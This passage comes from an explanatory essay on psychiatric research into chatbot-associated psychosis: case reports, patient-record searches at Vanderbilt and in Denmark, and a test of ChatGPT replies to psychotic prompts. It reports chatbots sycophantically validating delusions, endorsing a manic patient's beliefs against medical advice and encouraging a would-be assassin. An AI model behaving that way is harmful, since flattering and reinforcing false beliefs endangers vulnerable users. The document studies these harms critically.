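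### Jutla's objection and Pierre's reply

Pierre also lists the deification of chatbots and poor "AI literacy" among his concerns, but Amandeep Jutla, a Columbia neuropsychiatrist, thinks this misplaces the blame. In his letter about the case, he argues that users regard chatbots as godlike because companies encourage them to. Companies give chatbots a conversational interface, which decades of research have shown to be persuasive, sell them under the science-fiction name "AI", and give them faintly mystical logos. Their chief executives compare the products to PhD-level experts and Nobel laureates. Jutla likens this to the gambling industry, which steered research away from its own practices and towards problem gamblers. In his view, teaching people how chatbots work won't be enough, because Ms. A already knew how they work and that wasn't enough for her.

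One can answer that a risk factor isn't an accusation, and that doctors who say smoking raises the risk of cancer aren't excusing tobacco companies. But Jutla's point also affects the causal question. If the product and its marketing produce the deification, then it is part of what the chatbot does to people and shouldn't be counted among the weaknesses they brought with them. In some cases that look like a chatbot worsening a user's vulnerability, the industry would then have helped to create that vulnerability.

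In his reply, published in 2026, Pierre concedes that safer products matter as well as safer habits, and he wants chatbots that flatter less, recognise signs of mental illness and carry stronger warnings. The case report had already called for regulation. He still thinks that makers and users share the responsibility, as he had told PBS, and he prefers to compare chatbots with tobacco and guns. He notes that those industries have often made their products safer only after lawsuits or government regulation.

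Pierre isn't hopeful that chatbot companies will do better. When OpenAI released the less sycophantic GPT-5, many customers complained. He concludes that the sycophancy that endangers some users may also be what makes chatbots popular with everyone else. If he's right, a company that removes it will lose customers, even if AI literacy improves.

Pierre worries more about people who will never see a psychiatrist. He calls AI-associated psychosis a "canary in the coal mine" because a program that encourages delusions could also encourage more ordinary false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories and science denial. In *Chatbot-Generated Propaganda Threatens Democracy* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), Pierre and the psychiatrist Allen Frances argue that chatbots can also produce disinformation on a massive scale. Pierre expects the deliberate use of AI for propaganda to do more harm than AI-associated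 psychosis.

Propaganda is a somewhat different danger, since a propagandist chooses the message, whereas nobody at OpenAI wanted Ms. A to look for her brother. The warning about conspiracy theories follows more directly from Pierre's account. Augustin and colleagues suggest that when previously healthy people develop these beliefs, the process may be more like being drawn into a conspiracy theory or a cult than like schizophrenia. But a canary is useful to miners because the gas that kills it will eventually kill them too. If most of the affected users were already ill, as Pierre believes, we may not learn much from their reactions about how chatbots affect everyone else.

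## What do patient records and other studies add to single cases?

Pierre's view that AI use worsens psychosis more often than it causes it rests on a handful of patients at one hospital. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville have since searched the records of more than 200,000 people for the same kind of case. Their results mostly fit his view, but they found only 28 such patients and knew them only through their doctors' notes.

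### The Vanderbilt search

Clinicians at Vanderbilt studied patient records after seeing more patients arrive with delusions about AI, according to Psychiatric News. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, started with 215,712 people who had received mental health care there between December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, and April 2026. They searched the notes for words related to AI and kept only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder. Two raters then read the notes, discarded accidental matches and sorted the patients into groups. They agreed about 86% of the time, and a third researcher settled the disagreements.

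That left 73 patients. The team classed 28 of them as having "AI psychosis", meaning that chatbot use had made their psychosis worse. Another 17 had used a chatbot in a neutral way, for example to look up recipes. Pierre's definition would include these patients, but the team's doesn't. The remaining 28 had delusions involving AI, but their notes didn't mention any chatbot use. Someone might believe that an AI is steering his thoughts, for example, without having used a chatbot.

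As many patients had delusions involving AI but no documented chatbot use as had got worse while using a chatbot. This gives some support to the suggestion by Pierre and his co-authors that AI turns up in delusions partly because it is everywhere. However, some of the patients with no documented use may have used a chatbot without telling anybody.

The 28 cases also can't show that chatbots make psychosis worse, because the raters counted a case as "AI psychosis" only if chatbot use seemed to have had that effect. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review of how patients use language models, concludes that the evidence so far can't establish that chatbots cause psychosis or even make it worse. Pierre told PBS that there was evidence for both, which is true only if "evidence" includes the informed impressions of clinicians.

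### What 13 in 100,000 means

Twenty-eight patients out of 215,712 is 0.013%, or about 13 in every 100,000. This is a proportion of people who received mental health care, so it doesn't measure the risk that a chatbot will make its user psychotic. The 215,712 patients include people who sought help for depression and had never used ChatGPT, and they exclude chatbot users who have never sought mental health care. The proportion among patients with psychosis must be higher than 0.013%, since most people who receive mental health care have never been psychotic. The proportion among chatbot users could be higher or lower.

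The count of 28 is probably too low as well. It included a patient only if a doctor learned about the chatbot, thought it worth writing down and used one of the team's keywords. The Danish student described earlier, who thought he could predict the stock market, told the emergency department that some of his ideas had developed in correspondence with ChatGPT. Nobody asked him more about it, and his psychiatrist learned how much it had mattered only months after he went home. Nobody knows what fraction of such cases doctors document, but if it is one in five, the true figure for Vanderbilt's patients would be about 65 in 100,000.

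OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users in a given week show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. Bergson and colleagues say that their figure "converges" with this one, but the agreement is weak, because OpenAI's figure is five times as large and covers one week of users rather than three years of patients.

A search in Denmark covered a wider range of harms. Researchers looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and various misspellings in the notes of about 54,000 psychiatric patients, and found 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed their mental health, 11 of them through delusions. Those 11 amount to about 20 in every 100,000 patients, somewhat above the Vanderbilt figure, but the researchers warn against treating their results as a rate, because nobody had systematically asked the patients about chatbots. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who worked on both that search and the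 student's case, says in Aarhus University's *New research* that chatbots are risky for people with severe illnesses such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Such notes became more frequent over time, but that would have happened anyway as more patients started using chatbots and more doctors thought to ask about them.

### The wave that didn't come

John Torous, the Harvard psychiatrist who dislikes the label "AI psychosis", expected a wave of patients when he read the press reports. He told the Harvard Gazette that the wave never came and that people aren't arriving at hospital saying "AI caused this."

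His experience is compatible with that of the Vanderbilt clinicians, even though they saw a rise. Doctors documented 24 of the 28 Vanderbilt cases after May 2024, or about one a month in a large medical centre. A psychiatrist could easily work there for a year without meeting one. Pierre's remark that such cases are "actually fairly rare" in people with no earlier problems holds up well so far, at least for people who reach a hospital.

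Torous's point about what patients say is weaker. People with delusions often don't think they are ill, so they are unlikely to blame a chatbot for making them ill. The Danish student saw nothing abnormal about his condition when he was admitted, and he blamed ChatGPT only after he recovered.

OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model Ms. A was using when she first became ill, in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues point out that this model was sycophantic but acknowledge they can't show it was the cause. The timing is poor evidence against GPT-4o in particular, because the OpenAI statement they cite on its sycophancy dates from April 2025, nearly a year after the release, and chatbots in general had become more popular by then.

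### Four roles for a chatbot

The Vanderbilt team also sorted the 28 patients by the role the chatbot had played, using roles from *Beyond artificial intelligence psychosis* (Flathers, Roux and Torous, 2026). That paper, from Torous's digital psychiatry group at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, argues that "AI psychosis" lumps together different problems that call for different remedies.

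| Role | What the chatbot does | Closest of Pierre's terms | Vanderbilt patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Sets off new symptoms in a previously healthy person | AI-induced | 3 |
| Amplifier | Worsens symptoms the person already has | AI-exacerbated | 18 |
| Co-author | Helps to develop a harmful story over many exchanges | None | 0 |
| Object | Becomes the subject of the delusion | None | 6 |

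The raters couldn't fit the last of the 28 patients into any role. Pierre's broadest term, "AI-associated", covers all four.

Flathers and his co-authors mention a father whose question about pi grew into more than 300 hours of conversation and delusions about formulas that could alter reality. If he was healthy beforehand, the chatbot was a catalyst. They also mention an Australian woman in the early stages of psychosis who got worse when a chatbot validated her distorted beliefs. In her case, the chatbot was an amplifier. Torous's example of a chatbot as co-author is the one that encouraged a young man who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen. To illustrate a chatbot as the object of a delusion, he imagines someone developing schizophrenia who decides that a chatbot has supernatural powers. Taking the chatbot away would probably not stop the schizophrenia.

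The distinction between catalyst and object is useful because a chatbot can be the object of a delusion it did not cause, as in Torous's example. Such a delusion can look like the clearest case of a chatbot causing one. But the roles overlap, since "catalyst" and "amplifier" describe what the chatbot did to the illness, while "object" describes what the delusion is about. A chatbot can easily be both an amplifier and an object. The Vanderbilt raters had to choose one role for each patient, and they agreed 83% of the time.

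The raters probably found no chatbots acting as co-authors because they had only the doctors' notes. Reading the messages makes it easier to see that a chatbot developed a story with someone over hundreds of exchanges. Ms. A's doctors needed her logs to see how ChatGPT had built on her idea about her brother. *The Parallel Consultation* similarly notes that some patients tell their doctors they use a chatbot but not what they discuss with it.

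### Why a first episode can be an amplified one

Seventeen of the 28 patients with "AI psychosis" (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 18% of the neutral users and 29% of those who had AI in their delusions but no documented chatbot use. The raters considered chatbots a catalyst in only three cases, so the higher first-episode rate alone does not show that chatbots were making healthy people ill.

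Bergson and colleagues dated the first episode from when a patient first came to psychiatrists with psychotic symptoms, which may have started months before. For example, a woman might suspect her neighbours from January, start discussing them with a chatbot in March and reach a hospital in April. She would count as a first-episode patient, even though the chatbot may have amplified symptoms she already had. The raters classed the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 cases, but only 11 of the Vanderbilt patients were past their first episode, so at least seven of the 18 must have been in their first.

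Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a patient whose chatbot use came mostly after his delusions began. The 19-year-old believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission, and he avoided drinking water in case it dissolved them. Doctors diagnosed first-episode psychosis and put him on an antipsychotic. Six weeks later he had improved only a little and was spending most evenings alone with an AI program. The program may have affected him, but it didn't start the delusions he came in with.

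Twenty-five of the 28 patients at Vanderbilt had a history of psychiatric medication, so at least 14 of the 17 in their first psychotic episode did too. If they took the medication before they became psychotic, they had already needed psychiatric help, like Ms. A, who had never been psychotic but had three psychiatric diagnoses.

But researchers don't quite agree on what an amplifier is. Torous told the Harvard Gazette that the patient must have a documented history of psychosis or delusions, which would exclude nearly everyone in a first episode. In the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, an amplifier instead reinforces "prodromal" symptoms, the early signs that precede a full episode. By Torous's spoken definition, no more than 11 of the Vanderbilt patients could count as amplified, and the other first-episode cases would have to be called something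 else.

The study supports Pierre's view that chatbots worsen illness more often than they cause it, by 18 cases to 3, but the ratio depends on where one draws the line between the two. It also depends on what the notes contain, since a rater who finds an old anxiety prescription in a patient's chart will hesitate to call that patient previously healthy. The preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, states that AI "most often exacerbated an existing condition". The published version says only that chatbots "may amplify" symptoms, which is about as much as the notes can support.

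Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told Psychiatric News that early psychosis is confusing and that people going through it are "hungry for answers". A chatbot will supply answers at any hour, which could plausibly explain why people in a first episode would be especially affected. This explanation also fits Pierre's suggestion that chatbots can turn a delusion-like belief into a delusion.

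The difference could also reflect when doctors hear about chatbot use. They question new patients at length, so they are most likely to hear about a chatbot feeding a delusion at a first visit. Someone with long-standing schizophrenia has years of routine appointments, any of which might produce a passing mention of using a chatbot for recipes. Both patterns would raise the share of first episodes among the "AI psychosis" cases and lower it among the neutral ones, even if chatbots were equally harmful to everyone with psychosis.

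### A closer look at one possible catalyst

The Danish student's case is the strongest published candidate for the catalyst row. In August 2026, Østergaard's team reported that the student developed mania and delusions over eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use, without the psychiatric history, medication or lost sleep that complicate Ms. A's case.

The student's case also shows the order of events more clearly than that of Ms. A, whose chatbot use and delusions began within a couple of days of each other. The student uploaded his diary to ChatGPT about three months before he went into hospital, and his family first noticed a change in him about a month after the upload. If heavy chatbot use were only a symptom of psychosis, as in one of Sarma's three possibilities, one would expect signs of illness when it began. But the upload was itself slightly odd and may have been the first sign of mania,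 before his family could see it.

The chat log also changed his diagnosis. His doctors had been unsure whether he had mania or a short-lived psychotic disorder, because he had slept well and kept up his daily life. When they read the log months later, they saw how grandiose he had been and diagnosed a single manic episode with psychotic symptoms. Logs can evidently help doctors make a diagnosis even if they never establish what caused the illness.

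Seven months after leaving hospital, the student was well and working full-time, though he had never taken the antipsychotic his doctors prescribed. Because episodes of mania usually end, his quick recovery doesn't establish that the illness came from the chatbot's influence and passed with it. Many people who have one manic episode have another years later. If he does, his doctors will probably conclude that he had bipolar disorder all along, though ChatGPT might still have brought on the first episode.

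For Pierre, the case strengthens the claim that chatbots can sometimes induce psychosis in people with no significant history. It doesn't affect his claim that chatbots more often worsen existing psychosis.

A London case shows how much a patient's background matters. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties who became manic after taking several drugs. ChatGPT endorsed his "spiritual awakening" and contradicted medical advice. Someone who read only his conversations might blame the chatbot as much as in the student's case, but the drugs are a much more likely cause of his illness, and the chatbot seems to have made it worse.

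Press accounts often lack this kind of background. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues had to rely on them for their Lancet Psychiatry review, *Artificial intelligence-associated delusions and large language models*, because there were hardly any clinical reports at the time. They used these accounts to sketch how someone might drift from everyday chatbot use into delusion, and Østergaard's team say the student fits the sketch perfectly. This mildly supports the theory, which is close to Pierre's own. But Torous warns that media reports may leave out details such as a family history of schizophrenia, and reviewing more reports doesn't supply the missing details.

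### Testing the chatbot instead of the patient

A different approach is to say psychotic things to a chatbot and see how it replies. Shen, Hamati and colleagues did this with three versions of ChatGPT in August 2025 and reported the results in *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (2026). Their co-authors include Ragy Girgis, whose scale of conviction appeared earlier, and Amandeep Jutla, who criticised Pierre's emphasis on AI literacy.

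Shen and colleagues wrote 79 statements that a person with psychosis might type, covering delusional ideas, suspiciousness, grandiosity, hallucinations and disorganised speech. They paired each with a control statement of similar length and structure. An invented example would pair "My neighbours have been replaced by actors, so how do I catch them out?" with "My neighbours have hired some actors, so how do I get tickets?" The team gave all 158 prompts to GPT-5, GPT-4o and the free version available without an account. Clinicians then rated each reply as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate, without knowing which version had produced it.

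All three versions did badly, and the free one did worst. News accounts give different figures for the free version because the study included two analyses. PsyPost's figure of almost 26 comes from the main analysis, which took the three versions together and produced an odds ratio of 25.84 for the free version, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12 to 54. The figure of 43 in Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) comes from a secondary analysis, which took each version separately and produced odds ratios of 43.37 for the free version, 14.15 for GPT-4o and 9.08 for GPT-5. The main figure is the better one to quote.

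Both figures are ratios of odds, so they don't mean that a bad reply was 26 or 43 times as likely, although that is how they are described in the study's own summary. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose 5% of control prompts got a less than appropriate reply, which is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 26 gives 26 to 19, or a chance of about 58%. That would be nearly 12 times as likely, which is still a terrible result for the chatbot.

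Jutla told PsyPost that GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave inappropriate replies at statistically the same rate, even though OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as safer. The confidence intervals overlap, but they are so wide that a real improvement could have gone undetected. Ms. A found GPT-5 harder to manipulate, and she may have been right. OpenAI had also released at least two newer versions by the time the study came out, so its results describe models that people were already moving away from.

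The study supports Pierre's account of how chatbots behave, because ChatGPT often failed to respond properly to signs of psychosis. But the prompts were made up and no patient read the replies, so the study can't show how much harm, if any, such replies would do. It also doesn't test immersion, since Pierre worries about conversations that go on all night and each test consisted of one prompt and one reply. Bergson and colleagues cite later simulations in which GPT-4o did particularly poorly in long conversations, while the newer GPT-5.2 was more likely to challenge delusional premises.

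### The chat-log study

Pierre and Sarma are working with colleagues at UCSF and Stanford on a study that would combine the two kinds of evidence by comparing patients' chat logs with their medical records. In January 2026, López González reported that the study would start later in the year. By the autumn, Sarma told UCSF Magazine that the team was inviting patients at UCSF's psychiatry and behavioural health clinics to send in their logs.

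The researchers want to know whether people's writing changes when they are depressed, manic or psychotic, for example whether they use different words or talk more. Sarma hopes to find markers of an approaching crisis, which companies could use to restrict someone's access to a chatbot or to alert a child's parents. A marker can predict an illness without causing it, as the showers do for Sarma's manic patient.

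Still, the logs could help establish cause. Because they are timestamped, the researchers could check whether a patient's use rose before the first signs of illness or only after them, and whether a strange idea came first from the patient or from the chatbot. Messages sent at four in the morning would also give a rough record of lost sleep. If heavy use usually began only after patients were already unwell, Pierre's "dose effect" would look much weaker. If patients with similar histories did worse when their chatbots agreed with them more, that would be stronger evidence that sycophancy is harmful than any single case report can provide.

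Sarma's group is also developing a questionnaire on problematic chatbot use. Its questions cover whether people prefer the chatbot to their family and friends, how often they believe it over a human expert and whether they think it is conscious. They come close to what Pierre means by immersion and deification, which neither the Vanderbilt notes nor Shen's prompts could measure.

But everyone in the chat-log study will already be a psychiatric patient, so it can't show how many people talk to chatbots just as much and stay well. It will also miss patients who won't share their logs, and someone who thinks ChatGPT is phishing her, as Ms. A did, may well refuse. The logs it does collect, like Ms. A's, may reveal little about what patients believed before they started chatting.
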